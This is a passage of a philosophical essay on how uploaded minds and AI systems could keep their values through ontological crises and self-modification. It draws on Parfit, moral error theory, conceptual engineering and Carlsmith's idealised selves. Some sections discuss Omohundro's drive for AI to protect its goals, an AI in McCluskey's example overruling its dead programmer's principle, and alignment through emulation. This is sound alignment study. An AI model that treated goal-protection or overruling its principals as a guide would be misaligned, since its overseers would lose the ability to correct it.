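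The rule gives a less clear answer when the operator runs a second copy. In Parfit's formula, PI = R + U, personal identity is made of relation R and uniqueness. If the value passes to both together, the upload loses what it cared about as soon as the second copy starts, but if it passes to R alone, the upload loses little or nothing. Parfit had good reasons for choosing R, but they came from thinking about what could plausibly matter rather than from knowing what identity is made of.

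Lewis's method doesn't help much here. If "my future self" means the one who will wake up with my memories, two people fill the role equally well, so the phrase names nobody. Asking what uploads would think if they had grown up dividing is not much better. They probably wouldn't fear it, but they might also have learned not to mind their operators deleting the spare copies, if that had happened every night.

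The upload's wish for its friend's happiness is easy to translate while the parts of happiness go together. Suppose she is an upload too, and that her pleasure has always risen and fallen with how far she gets what she wants. Learning that both are variables in a computer gives nobody a reason to care less about them. It also makes no difference which of them is the real happiness. If P measures her pleasure and D how far she gets what she wants, and the two are always equal, then

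H = *a*P + (1 − *a*)D

gives the same number for every *a* between 0 and 1.

She then upgrades her mind, after which P and D can differ. One possible life would give her a P of 8 and a D of 2, and another a P of 3 and a D of 6. The first life has an H of 2 + 6*a* and the second an H of 6 − 3*a*, so the first is better if *a* is more than 4/9 and worse if it is less. By default both parts inherit the value, but the rule doesn't specify *a*, and everything the upload remembers about her fits every possible *a* equally well.

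It could ask her, as the aliens would ask their Queen. But before the upgrade she might have no opinion, because she had never had to choose, and afterward her answer would come from a mind that the upgrade had changed.

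## When nothing in the new picture fits the old concept

The rescue rule transfers a value to whatever its object turns out to be made of, so it doesn't help when the object turns out not to exist. Suppose an upload pays into a fund every month to keep its server running thirty years from now, because it expects to be there. It then becomes convinced that persisting selves have never existed. It finds only a series of mental states, each causing the next, and concludes that these are too unlike what it meant by "me" to count as one. It still has to decide whether to keep paying into the fund.

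Philosophers have discussed a very similar problem about morality. Moral error theorists think that words like "wrong" refer to nothing. On the usual version of the view, calling stealing wrong implies that everyone has a reason not to steal, whatever they want, and there are no reasons of that kind. Matt Lutz (2014), in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, asks what people who accept this should do next. In his example, Errol has just finished a dissertation defending error theory. His friend Rachel, watching a news report about a serial killer, says how awful it is and waits for him to agree.

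Lutz means the "should" in this question instrumentally, since it can't be moral. The question is which response best serves goals that nearly everyone has, such as holding true beliefs and getting along with friends. An upload that no longer believes in persisting selves can still ask this, because it has goals now, even if nobody has them for long. An upload that also no longer believed in desires would have trouble stating the question.

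### Abolishing the concept, keeping it or pretending

When chemists learned that phlogiston didn't exist, they stopped believing in it and stopped talking and acting as though it did. Abolitionists recommend doing the same with morality. An abolitionist upload would drop every thought that involves a lasting self and cancel Friday's payment, unless it had some other reason to pay for a stranger's server.

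Lutz doubts that humans could give up moral thinking, because they learn it very young and may even be born with it. The upload could perhaps do so by editing itself. This makes abolition easier but riskier, since a human who tries to give up the idea of a self and regrets it will still have the idea, while the upload may have deleted it.

Abolitionists think morality does more harm than good, as well as being false, as Kalf (2023) explains in *Which answers to the now what question collapse into abolitionism (if any)?* Richard Garner, for example, argued that moralising inflames disputes and makes compromise harder. The upload could make a similar complaint about the concept of the self, which is closely linked to selfishness and the fear of death. But the students who read that people change a great deal became less willing to wait for money as well as more generous, so the concept seems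 to be useful too.

Jonas Olson thinks error theorists should keep their moral beliefs and attend to error theory only in places like the seminar room. He compares this to listening to a politician who is a notorious liar but a brilliant speaker. While she talks, we may believe her, although we still have the standing belief that what she says is false. Lutz replies that we have changed our minds for the length of the speech. He thinks Olson must be recommending either contradictory beliefs or repeatedly changing one's mind.

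Most people already cope with physics in something like Olson's way, and it might suit an upload that lived like a human. But it works only if everyday occasions are separate from critical ones. An upload that copies itself every Monday has to ask routinely which future person it will be, so it would face critical occasions for much of the week. It could also look up both beliefs at once, which would make the contradiction hard to miss.

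Richard Joyce recommends pretending instead. By this he means going along with a claim in some situations but rejecting it when thinking most critically. Jaquet and Naar, in *Moral Beliefs for the Error Theorist?*, give the example of an actress who says in character that there is a witch in the woods, but denies it when she discusses the film. They suspect that Olson's proposal may differ from Joyce's only in name. The main benefit of pretending is self-control, because people who think of an action as simply forbidden are less likely to give in to temptation than people who weigh its drawbacks each time.

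Lutz objects that a pretence strong enough to change what we do amounts to self-deception. People who enjoy a play don't run onto the stage to save the princess. If the upload is tempted to spend Friday's money on faster hardware, it has to resist by thinking "but I'll need that server", which it knows is false.

Humans may get round this by not looking too closely. *Yes to moral fictionalism; no to religious fictionalism* (Joyce, 2023) defends a version of the view based on "self-distraction", modelled partly on Mill's idea that the way to be happy is to aim at something else. Distraction would be difficult for a mind that can see all its own workings. The upload could lock the relevant records until the payment had gone through, but some part of it would have to remember why they were locked and when to open them. The rest of the upload would then be deceived for its own good, whereas an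 actress knows she is pretending.

Pretending also has a less obvious problem. Gerritsen (2022) argues in *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism* that people who keep a fiction only because it is useful have no reason to keep the parts that aren't. They should pretend that lying is wrong, for example, only if pretending this serves them better than not doing so. An upload that kept "me" as a useful story would similarly have to ask which version of the story was most useful. Perhaps it would do best to count as "me" only those successors that were cheap to run. Its earlier self would have been appalled, so this would be value drift, even though every step seemed sensible.

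The upload also can't easily pretend alone. Joyce, in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, points out that someone who spits on the carpet can't excuse it by saying they were only pretending to be rude. Similarly, if the upload tells a friend who believes in selves "I'll pay you back next year", it has made a promise, even if it was privately pretending.

The same paper is mainly about pretending that beliefs and desires exist, which is even harder. Make-believe seems to be the same everyday kind of mental state, so anyone who recommends it appears to be recommending something they think doesn't exist. Joyce suggests a way out by comparing mental states to witchcraft. There were no witches, but the women accused of witchcraft may have had something in common, such as threatening men's power. Likewise, something distinctive may happen in the brains of people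 we describe as pretending, and a fictionalist could recommend that, whatever neuroscientists end up calling it. Pretending that there are selves doesn't raise this difficulty, because a series of states could keep up a pretence without anyone lasting through it.

### Finding a substitute

Lutz proposes replacing the failed concept with the nearest one that refers to something. He divides what people believe about a thing into negotiable and non-negotiable parts. For example, if there were an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator who had never given Moses the Ten Commandments, we would say that God exists and that the story about Moses is false. But we wouldn't call a creator God if it weren't good. When nothing satisfies all the non-negotiable parts, Lutz recommends keeping those that something does satisfy. He calls the result the "salvaged concept".

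The upload could list its old beliefs about "me": there was exactly one of it, it stayed the same thing through every change, it remembered its past, it carried out its earlier plans, and its future pains were the ones to dread. Relation R fits the claims about memory and plans, and perhaps the one about dread, but not the claims about number and permanence. If something can be a self without fitting those last two claims, the upload has merely learned something surprising about selves. Otherwise, there are no selves and relation R is a substitute, though the upload can make the payment on Friday in either case.

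This has some precedent. Jaquet and Naar mention that J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist about morality, proposed reforming the concept of personal identity in a 1976 book on Locke and thought that ethics needed a similar reform.

Substitution involves some dishonesty. When Errol tells Rachel that the killer is awful, he means that he strongly disapproves, and he knows she will take him to mean something else. Lutz thinks this is usually harmless. In his example, Steve and Rhonda are on a scavenger hunt for figures with four equal sides. Rhonda can't tell a rhombus from a square, so Steve points to a rhombus and says "There's a square", which tells her what she needs to know. The same goes for an upload that says "I'll be at your birthday party", since its friend mostly wants someone with its memories and affection to turn up. But if the friend asks, just before a major upgrade,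 whether the upload will really be the same person afterwards, it can't honestly say yes without explaining what it means.

In *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, Jaquet (2020) argues that substitution is abolition under another name, because a judgement that lacks a non-negotiable part of morality isn't a moral judgement. Someone who keeps saying "wrong" with a new meaning might as well say "rong". Jaquet thinks that only Joyce's kind of make-belief, of the proposals for replacing moral beliefs, keeps the old content. Kalf replies that abolitionists wouldn't accept a substitute, because other people would take them to be moralising again.

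This dispute is partly about labels, which the upload doesn't need to settle. But Jaquet is right that keeping the word isn't enough to preserve the concern. An upload that had stopped caring about its future could hide this from itself by using "me" for something it still cared about.

### When a new concept changes the subject

The same worry about changing the subject comes up in conceptual engineering, the project of revising concepts to improve them. P. F. Strawson raised it against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace everyday concepts with more exact ones, and McPherson and Plunkett (2024) use his objection to introduce the problem. For example, a philosopher who answers a question about knowledge by redefining "knowledge" may not have answered the original question.

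Some revisions leave the old concept usable. Chemists once thought that atoms were indivisible by definition, but the physicists who split them were still talking about atoms. Jaquet notes that people also went on making judgements about motion after learning that there is no absolute motion. It is hard to say what these cases have in common.

Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, observes that people who argue about whether conceptual engineering is possible often start from very different accounts. *How Not to Not Change the Subject* disputes her own answer, which it describes as the view that a concept's function is essential to it but its content isn't. On this view, a new concept that does the old one's job is a revision of it, not a replacement.

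This suits the upload quite well, because "me" has a function, which is to pick out someone whose future to provide for. Relation R can do that, but so can "whoever controls my bank account". People also use the concept to decide who must keep a promise and whose pain to dread, and after copying there may be no single successor who fits all these uses. If "function" means whatever natural selection favoured the concept for, it may have been to help humans have children, which the upload might not care about. The upload would still have to decide which function it valued, because the test doesn't settle that.

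Herman Cappelen allows that a topic can continue even when a word comes to apply to different things. He also holds that successful conceptual engineering changes the world as well as the word, so re-engineering "person" would change what a person is. This view is odd when applied to a copy that is about to be deleted. If everyone on the server started using "survive" so that the copy would survive as long as any other copy did, it would have no less to fear than before. Cappelen also doubts that anyone has much control over such changes.

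A more useful check might be whether the new concept can still give the upload a reason to do something it doesn't want to do. The old concept of "me" led the upload to save money that it wanted to spend, and sometimes to accept an unpleasant repair. If the new concept only supports what the upload was going to do anyway, it is probably about something different. This check isn't conclusive, since a new concept could require unwelcome things for reasons unrelated to the old one, so the upload should also check whether the reasons are similar.

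### No acceptable translation, or too many

Dai thought the search for a translation might fail completely. Many people can't accept values that seem arbitrary, so a translation has to be principled enough to satisfy them. But evolution put together our everyday models of the world piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to turn such a hodgepodge into anything else. If other approaches to moral philosophy also fail, Dai argued, feelings of nihilism would be legitimate, and we might do no better than the change-collecting robot that crashed.

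A reader replied that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few. Requiring the robot to keep collecting change in ordinary houses rules out few translations. If there are 20 kinds of unfamiliar case, with two possible verdicts on each, then 2²⁰ translations (just over a million) agree on every familiar case. More requirements would reduce that number, but the reader saw no reason to expect it to reach zero unless one requirement was that the right translation be unique.

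The dislike of arbitrariness is close to being that requirement. If several translations are equally good, choosing any one of them is arbitrary, so someone who refuses to choose arbitrarily must reject them all, even if there are a million. Dai and the reader could therefore both be right.

Some ties are easy to break. If the upload can't choose between caring about copy A and caring about copy B, it can care about both equally. But suppose a friend loses some of her memories in a hardware fault. Any cut-off for how much she must remember to count as having survived would be arbitrary. The upload could say instead that she has survived to a degree, but she may have kept half of all her memories and 90% of the ones she ever thought about, and nothing in the old concept favours one measure over the other.

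People put up with some arbitrariness. Countries let people vote at 16 or 18, and nobody thinks elections are meaningless because 17 would have worked as well. Arbitrariness is more disturbing when the question is whether a friend is dead. But the dislike of arbitrariness is only one of the upload's values, and it needn't override the rest. The upload could adopt the least arbitrary translation it can find and regret that the translation isn't better. This seems more reasonable than nihilism, although it won't satisfy anyone who feels that a value settled by convention isn't worth having.

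Another reader of Dai's post described two weeks of depression after concluding that the universe had no meaning. The depression lifted when the reader decided that they cared about things because they were built to, and that this was good enough. This is one person's report, and their everyday concepts were still intact, but it suggests people can keep valuing things without the justification they once thought they needed.

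### People who exist now

It is fairly obvious how humans would want to resolve most examples of ontological crises. In *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey deliberately constructed an exception. A programmer gives a powerful AI the principle that only people who exist at present matter morally. The AI accepts changes to its ethics only from the programmer, who then dies. The programmer had assumed, like Newton, that the whole universe shares a single present moment. According to relativity, it doesn't, and by this time humans have begun to settle other galaxies.

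Two observers who pass each other at a speed *v* disagree about what is happening "now" at a distance *L* by about *vL*/*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. The difference is negligible over everyday distances, but it grows with distance. The Earth's rotation carries a computer on the equator at about 465 metres a second, first towards a distant galaxy and, twelve hours later, away from it. If the galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away in the plane of the equator, the computer's "now" there swings by nearly eight years every day. If an upload running on that computer values only people who exist now, a child in that galaxy could start to matter to it in the morning and stop mattering by the evening.

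McCluskey considered six ways in which the AI might resolve this:

| What the AI might do | Who would matter | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use its own frame of reference | People who exist now, given how the AI is moving | Copies of the AI moving at different speeds could disagree by centuries without disagreeing about any facts |
| Pick a standard frame | People who exist now in that frame | The choice looks arbitrary, and many frames might eventually enter black holes |
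| Use its past light cone | People whose birth the AI could in principle have observed | This is probably not why anyone adopts the principle |
| Use its future light cone | Everyone except people whose birth the AI could still affect | This could include astronomical numbers of distant descendants |
| Decide that the principle is objectively wrong | People of all times equally | The AI has overruled its programmer |
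| Guess what the programmer would have chosen instead | Depends on the guess | The programmer might have kept the principle |

Using the AI's own frame is closest to what the programmer meant, but it gives the most absurd results. McCluskey thought the other options would appeal to an AI that cared about the programmer's reasons for adopting the principle. McCluskey would have preferred the last option if the programmer would have given up the principle, but stipulated that the programmer would reasonably have thought some other option served their goals better. McCluskey found all six options somewhat counterintuitive but didn't claim that any was wrong, and was unsure how to resolve the case.

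An upload would be better placed than this AI, because it could ask itself why it had cared about people who exist now. But its reason might not have been precise enough to let it choose between light cones, since someone who has always lived among people on one planet has never needed that precision.

### Whether any translation is the right one

When several translations remain, it matters whether one of them could be correct. Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists these possibilities:

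1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover them and come to share similar preferences.
2. There are such facts, but they motivate only part of each mind, so most beings end up with some shared moral values and some of their own.
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences. These might include the right way to deal with an ontological crisis.
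4. There are no facts of that kind either. Each mind has to think about what it wants until it makes up its mind, but at least each mind's thinking settles on one answer.
5. As in 4, each mind has to decide, but its answer may depend on the order in which it meets the arguments, or on whether it had a cup of coffee first.
6. There are no facts about what anyone should do, or even about what is rational.

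Dai thought that Yudkowsky's view was closest to 3, or perhaps 4. When a reader asked how the two differ, Dai answered that on 3, someone could think carefully, reach a stable answer and still have the wrong values *for them*, while on 4 there is no fact for a stable answer to get wrong.

Dai supports 3 by arguing that it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. This may not be so strange, because facts about rationality might rule out inconsistent preferences without determining which consistent ones a confused mind should adopt. Similarly, there are facts about which sentences are grammatical in French and which in Japanese, but they don't determine which language a child should learn.

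Dai has also pointed out that these views have different consequences for uploads. If view 3 is true, a human upload may not be good enough at philosophy to find the correct translation of its own values, and something else might do it better. If view 4 is true, perhaps nobody can work out the upload's values without, in effect, running the upload.

An upload could gather some evidence by restoring ten copies of itself from the same backup and giving them the same arguments in different orders. If the copies reached very different answers, that would support 5, although 3 could still be true if some of them had made mistakes. If they all agreed, 5 would look less likely, but this wouldn't show whether 3 or 4 was true, because they might all have made the same mistake. The upload shouldn't try this unless it is willing to keep all ten copies running afterwards, since they might disagree about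 whether it may delete them.

While the upload is unsure, it should keep its old feelings and memories. They are its best evidence of the right translation if there is one, and if there isn't, it will have to rely on them to decide. It should therefore not delete its concern for the future because of an argument it found convincing this week. It should make Friday's payment and treat relation R as a provisional substitute for the self.

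When a decision can't wait, the upload could look for an option that most of the remaining translations allow. For example, it can stop a copy and save the file instead of deleting it if the server is full. This would probably be acceptable whether the copy is the upload itself, somebody else or nobody at all, provided that somebody can restart it.

Waiting is less useful if 5 is true, because further thought may only move the upload further from where it started. The upload could record its first considered answer and depart from it only for a good reason. That would give extra weight to whichever arguments it heard first, but if 5 is true, every stopping point depends partly on luck.

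## How an upload could redesign its mind without losing its values

An agent that can rewrite its own mind has a reason to leave its goals alone, because changing them could lead it to act against the goals it has now. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro expected any sufficiently advanced AI system to protect its goals unless its designers prevented it. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. Everything it does from then on is a disaster by its original standards. Yudkowsky made the same point with a pill that makes people enjoy murder. Anyone who doesn't want people to die will refuse the pill, because they can foresee what they would do after taking it.

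People apply this rule loosely. They travel, go to university and have children, knowing that these often change what people care about. Mostly they think of themselves as finding things out, and it would seem silly to refuse to learn something in case it changed them.

An upload that protected its goals from change would have the same weakness. Suppose it stores the wish that its friends be happy and locks the file. In the notation used for Dai's robot, it has locked *U*. It then adopts a better model of minds and has to choose a translation, *f*. Under one translation, a friend who has merged with a stranger is still a friend, and under another she isn't. The upload acts on *U(f(t))*, so choosing *f* can change its behaviour as much as rewriting *U* would, but comparing the stored wish before and after will show no difference. Locking *f* as well would help only if the upload already knew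 which *f* was right.

An upload could refuse to learn anything that might cast doubt on its concepts, but then it would end up like the diamond-making agent that couldn't conceive of a nucleus. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to study themselves closely and state their goals explicitly, so that later versions would know what to preserve. But by studying itself this way, an upload may discover that its goals are about things it no longer believes in.

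### Losing the way back

In the Arbital article on rescue, Yudkowsky remarks that it is "perhaps lucky" that humans can't modify their own code. Someone who gives up a value because of an argument usually still has the feeling behind it, even if they think they shouldn't, so if the argument turns out to be bad, they can "just snap out" of believing it.

An upload could lose this protection gradually. Suppose it phones its sister every Sunday. It adopts a model of minds that predicts her behavior better than the concept of a person does, and then an argument convinces it that caring about persons is like valuing caloric fluid. On Sunday it still misses her, so it phones her anyway, and a human might go on like this for life.

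The upload can go further and turn down the feeling of missing her, for the respectable reason that the feeling might bias its judgement of the argument. Next, it rewrites its old memories in its new concepts to save space. The records of its conversations with her are still accurate, but looking them up no longer feels like remembering a person. Hardly anything in its mind now uses the everyday model of people, so it deletes the model.

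Omohundro allowed for something like the last step. He listed three odd cases in which an agent might change its own utility function. In the first, the function refers to itself, as when the agent wants its stored utility function to have the value zero. In the second, the agent adds a desire for revenge and shows it to an enemy as a deterrent. In the third, the function takes up a lot of storage, and the agent deletes parts that it expects never to use. Omohundro thought this third case unlikely to matter much, but an upload that believes there are no persons will expect never to use its concern for them.

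Suppose somebody then finds a mistake in the argument. A human would be relieved and pick up the phone. The upload can also accept the correction and agree that the argument misled its former self, but this gives it no reason to start caring again. Similarly, people who gave up stamp collecting because of a false rumour about prices don't have to resume it when they learn the truth. The upload may still have a backup from before the change, but restoring the old concern from it would now seem like installing a passion for stamps.

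Each step was reasonable given the one before, and only the first involved philosophy. If the mistake had been discovered a week earlier, the upload would have lost nothing.

### Understanding first, editing last

Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would want to "understand themselves in detail" before changing anything. A stricter rule than he proposed would have uploads edit their feelings last. An upload could study whatever it liked, but it wouldn't change a feeling until it had worked out what the feeling was about and what, if anything, the feeling should be about given its new understanding.

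This would have stopped the upload from weakening its feelings about its sister in response to a single argument. But the upload may then have to live for a long time with feelings it thinks are mistaken. It might dread deletion for decades while believing that deletion isn't terrible, much as the Tibetan monastics seem to have feared losing a self they didn't believe in.

The rule relies on a distinction between learning and editing that doesn't always hold. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist would call it brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterwards that it had shown them a better way to live. Carlsmith considers testing whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If a pattern of pixels could convince you of anything, you shouldn't trust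 what it convinces you of. But the test would also cast doubt on ordinary attachments, such as people's love of their home towns, because they would have grown attached to different towns if they had grown up elsewhere. It might also miss dangerous material that works only because of what it says.

An upload may also have to edit its mind before it can understand minds better. Humans can keep about seven items in mind at once, and a better model of minds might need thousands. The upload would then have to enlarge its mind to learn what it wanted to know before enlarging it. And if its feelings respond only to the old everyday pictures, it may stop having those feelings when it stops thinking in those pictures, even though nobody has edited the feelings themselves. It could spend an hour a day thinking in the old way to keep the pictures in use. That would take little of its time, but it would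 work only as long as the upload could still see a reason to do it.

### Small steps

A cautious upload might change itself only a little at a time and keep a backup of every version. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) shows how this can go wrong. Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would make him a murderer. Somebody then offers him $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity, so he accepts.

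Suppose every version of Gandhi is happy to become up to five percentage points less reluctant to murder, but no more. The first Gandhi takes five pills and means to stop at 95%. But the Gandhi at 95% decides about the sixth pill, and he doesn't mind going down to 90%. After twenty such decisions he has $100 million and no objection to murder. Backups wouldn't have saved him, because at each stage only the current Gandhi could have restored one, and he was content with how he was changing.

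Alexander proposes that the first Gandhi choose a stopping point and have someone else enforce it. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. The upload could similarly give its sister the only key to its editing software. It could write down its answers to a hundred questions about what it would do in various situations, and ask her to restore the last backup if more than five of those answers changed.

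This would catch a lot of ordinary value drift, but it would also undo some changes for the better, since five is an arbitrary number. Restoring a backup also does harm, which grows with time. The upload loses only a day if the sister acts within a day, but after twenty years she has to erase somebody with twenty years of memories who is probably begging her not to.

Ontological crises expose a further weakness. Gandhi's reluctance to kill varies along a single scale that every version of him understands, but the upload might give the same answers as before and mean different things by them. Asked if it would ever abandon a friend, it still says no, but its concept of a friend no longer includes one who has merged with a stranger. Questions about particular cases would help if someone had thought of the right cases beforehand, but a new ontology does most of its damage in cases nobody had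 thought of.

Some discoveries can't be absorbed gradually. The child in Armstrong's example, who is told to go west with an old map, can't learn in 1% steps that the world is round.

### Asking an earlier self

An upload could ask an unedited copy of itself to approve each change, because the copy can notice lost values that the enhanced versions may no longer care about.

A copy that runs all the time will change as it gains experience. If it ran 10,000 times faster than normal to keep up with a fast upload, it would live through about 27 years every day. A frozen copy stays the same, but waking it creates a new person each time, and that person must learn everything from the beginning and may not want to be switched off afterwards.

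An unedited judge can also block changes that would fix a fault. In an example from an online discussion, a depressed man called Charlie refuses a pill that would cure him permanently and without side effects. He is sure that things are terrible and doesn't want his future self to falsely believe that everything is fine. An unedited copy of Charlie, acting as judge, would veto the cure for the same reason.

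The main obstacle is that the earlier self may not be able to understand what it is asked to approve. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends who have done it all love it, and tell you that you can't know what it is like until you try. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes your preferences. Becoming a vampire is both, and Paul thinks having a first child often is too. You can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining the outcomes and picking the one you would like best. Your friends' enthusiasm isn't much help, because becoming vampires may have given them the tastes that make them enjoy it.

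Unlike Paul's chooser, an upload could test the change on a copy first. If the copy is delighted with the result, that is better evidence than a stranger's testimony, since the copy and the original were recently the same person. But it still doesn't show whether the copy has discovered something good or has merely come to like it. The upload could try to find out by restoring the copy's old mind while leaving it some memories of the enhanced period. However, the old mind can store only what fits its old concepts, so it might remember that everything made sense but not what it had understood.

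Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to find out what it is like and who they will become. That may be a good reason to have a child. An upload that chose enhancement for this reason would have to accept that it might become someone who doesn't care about its sister.

### Asking a later self

If the earlier self understands too little, perhaps the upload should defer to its later self. Philosophers have discussed a similar idea for other reasons. According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. An enhanced upload would be closer to such an advisor than anyone has been.

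In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel doubted that one mind could have all the information needed to compare possible lives. An advisor making that comparison must know what each life is like from the inside. But an advisor who has already lived several other lives can't experience what it is like to be an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers. The advisor could live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end, but someone would still have to weigh the memories against each other, and it isn't clear whose standards they should use. Uploads could live the separate lives by sending one copy into each, but they would have the same difficulty when the copies returned and disagreed.

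Sobel also worried that the advisor might see our lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead. Connie Rosati, in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), argued that taking in so much information would change someone's character and concerns. If so, it is hard to see why the advisor's wishes should have any authority over the original person.

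Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something no human has a concept for. He says that what they compute is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and compares it to abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather make a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which galaxy Joe says would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he can't tell whether that process has revealed something precious or created an alien.

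The advisor's confidence in its own values doesn't settle this. Someone could brainwash a person into wanting only paperclips and being grateful for the change, so almost any process could produce a mind that approves of it. Adding more checks doesn't settle it either. Carlsmith points out that if ten copies spend a thousand years examining each step, one can always ask why not a hundred copies and a billion years.

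Intermediate versions might close part of the gap. The first version can understand the second, the second can understand the third, and so on, so each version can judge the next change knowing what it involves. But as with Alexander's Gandhis, later versions might accept changes that the first would have rejected. The upload could ask each version to explain the latest change to the one before it, back to the first, but the explanation that reached the first might be too vague to judge the change by, such as "it's a bit like happiness".

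Carlsmith concludes that no idealised self has final authority. We can consult many of them as advisors, and trust them less as they become stranger, but we still have to choose. He finds it easiest to trust a sort of ghost that has unlimited time and patience and can go anywhere and see anything, but can't understand anything that he couldn't. This suggests that an upload should first give itself more time, better records and a clearer view of other people's lives, and add new kinds of thought later, if at all. Its earlier self would still be able to follow its reasoning after the first set of changes.

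### Agreement between different routes

The upload could also enhance several copies in different ways and accept a translation only if the copies reached it independently. One copy might get a larger working memory, another might live for a century at normal intelligence, and a third might start with neuroscience instead of philosophy. Carlsmith discusses the hope that different routes will converge, but the test that follows is new.

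Agreement protects against accidents of the route, such as reading the wrong novel first. It can't protect against a flaw that all the copies inherited. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a right translation, and a 5% chance that the original mind has a flaw that leads every copy to the same wrong one. If there is no such flaw, each copy independently has a 30% chance of going wrong, and when it does, it is equally likely to end up with any of ten wrong translations. The chance that a unanimous answer is wrong is then:

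| Copies that all agree | Chance that their answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 65% |

A second copy helps a lot, but as more are added, unanimity becomes more worrying. Ten fallible copies would rarely all be right, so if they all agree, they probably share a flaw. The upload should feel safer if seven agree and the other three each reach a different answer. These numbers are invented, but the general point doesn't depend on them. Whether there is a right translation at all is still open. For a meaningful test, the copies need to reach their translations by routes different enough that they could disagree.

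The drawback, as with any experiment on copies, is that the upload has to keep them all running afterwards. The three that diverged may also think they are the ones who got it right.

The test can be useful even when the copies disagree. Carlsmith notes that hardly any of his possible future selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. The upload could therefore use the copies only to rule out options, avoiding whatever nearly all of them reject.

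One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that how much to rely on such tests depends on how sure you already are of your values. People with no firm views lose little by adopting whatever their reflective selves agree on, but someone who is certain that they love their sister could lose something they thought worth fighting for. Carlsmith found this plausible, though he thought people who are very unsure of their values might have reason to be cautious too.

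### Keeping the old picture for evaluation

The last safeguard is for the upload to make all its predictions with the new model and all its judgements with the old one. It uses its new concepts to work out what a plan will do, turns the result into an everyday scene with people in it, and sees how it feels about the scene. Yudkowsky's advice to imagine warmth when thinking of moving particles is a modest form of this. The safeguard goes further by making the translation a permanent rule, even for a mind that could manage without it.

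The rule keeps the upload's feelings attached to something they can respond to, and it doesn't require an outside judge. It uses extra computing power, but probably not too much. A greater drawback is that if the new picture contains good things with no everyday equivalent, the upload will never value them, which Galaxy Joe would think tragic.

Converting plans into everyday scenes is a form of translation, so the upload has to choose the conversion carefully. The conversion will still make errors, and a clever planner will find them. Suppose many plans are equally good, but the conversion makes each one look better or worse by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one point. If the upload picks the best-looking of ten plans, that plan will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With a thousand plans the figure is 3.2, and with a million it is 4.9. As the upload's search becomes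 more powerful, it will increasingly choose plans because of errors in the scenes that represent them.

Omohundro described an extreme version of this problem, in which a chess-playing robot stops playing and just raises its count of wins. His solution, like de Blanc's, was to define goals in terms of the world, but an upload in an ontological crisis no longer has the concepts it needs to do that. It could search less hard for the best plan, or consider only plans whose results look much the same however it converts them into scenes. Both precautions would limit the damage, but the upload would also lose some of the benefits it hoped to get from a better mind.

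### Would the original approve?

In 2025 Cole Wyeth and several readers argued about how far uploads would stay true to their originals. Wyeth's essay, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, proposes that the most promising way to build a powerful AI that wants what a particular person wants is to emulate that person. Wyeth was confident that a typical emulation would care about its original at least a little, and thought that some people's emulations would care almost perfectly. But Wyeth expected a one-time upload to drift from its original unless it kept studying them, and thought their alignment would eventually weaken under most conditions.

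One reader was less hopeful even about the short term. They were fairly sure that their own values had changed in ten years, so they thought the values of a copy running much faster would soon diverge from theirs. The copy would also have experiences unlike anyone else's, such as finding conversation with normal people very dull.

Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change, and he found it hard to imagine hating a past self enough to let somebody kill him. The reader thought this endorsement was mostly an illusion. They estimated that 70% of it was a tautology, since everybody approves of the values they now have, and 20% was a habit of justifying past decisions. They thought only the remaining 10% counted, because there the earlier self would have said yes if asked. They added that after hundreds of years they might become someone they would now find horrifying.

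The reader also suggested that at four or five, Wyeth would have wanted the adult Wyeth to spend far more on sweets and toys. The reply was that both the child and the adult wanted to play with swords, and that children may not be complete agents anyway. Minds become much more stable once they mature. The reader agreed that they become more stable, but said that preferences still change over decades and that people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

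The percentages are guesses, but the reader is right that the endorsement that matters for value drift is the kind given before the change, since even the grateful paperclip-lover approves afterward. Yet the example of the child counts against giving the earlier self a veto. Few adults think they should have asked their five-year-old self's permission to lose interest in sweets, and the child couldn't have understood their later interests. An enhanced upload might say the same about the human it used to be. The appeal to maturity is also weaker for uploads than for humans, because adults are stable partly because their brains have finished developing, and enhancement would restart that development.

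Wyeth thought it "seems very hard" for an emulation to improve itself repeatedly while keeping its values. Perhaps the safest improvement is for the emulation to write software that works for reasons it understands, and use that software as a tool. This doesn't change its concepts or feelings, though Wyeth doubted that tools would be enough.

Another reader asked what would happen if one company used only human uploads and another was willing to build minds that could hold a million items in working memory, split into several personalities and merge again. The second company might well win. Wyeth suggested that governments could ban reckless modifications, or that uploads might find ways to improve themselves with almost no loss to their values. If neither happened, uploads might have to skip most of the safeguards, even good ones, to keep up.

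### Whether inquiry and fixed values can go together

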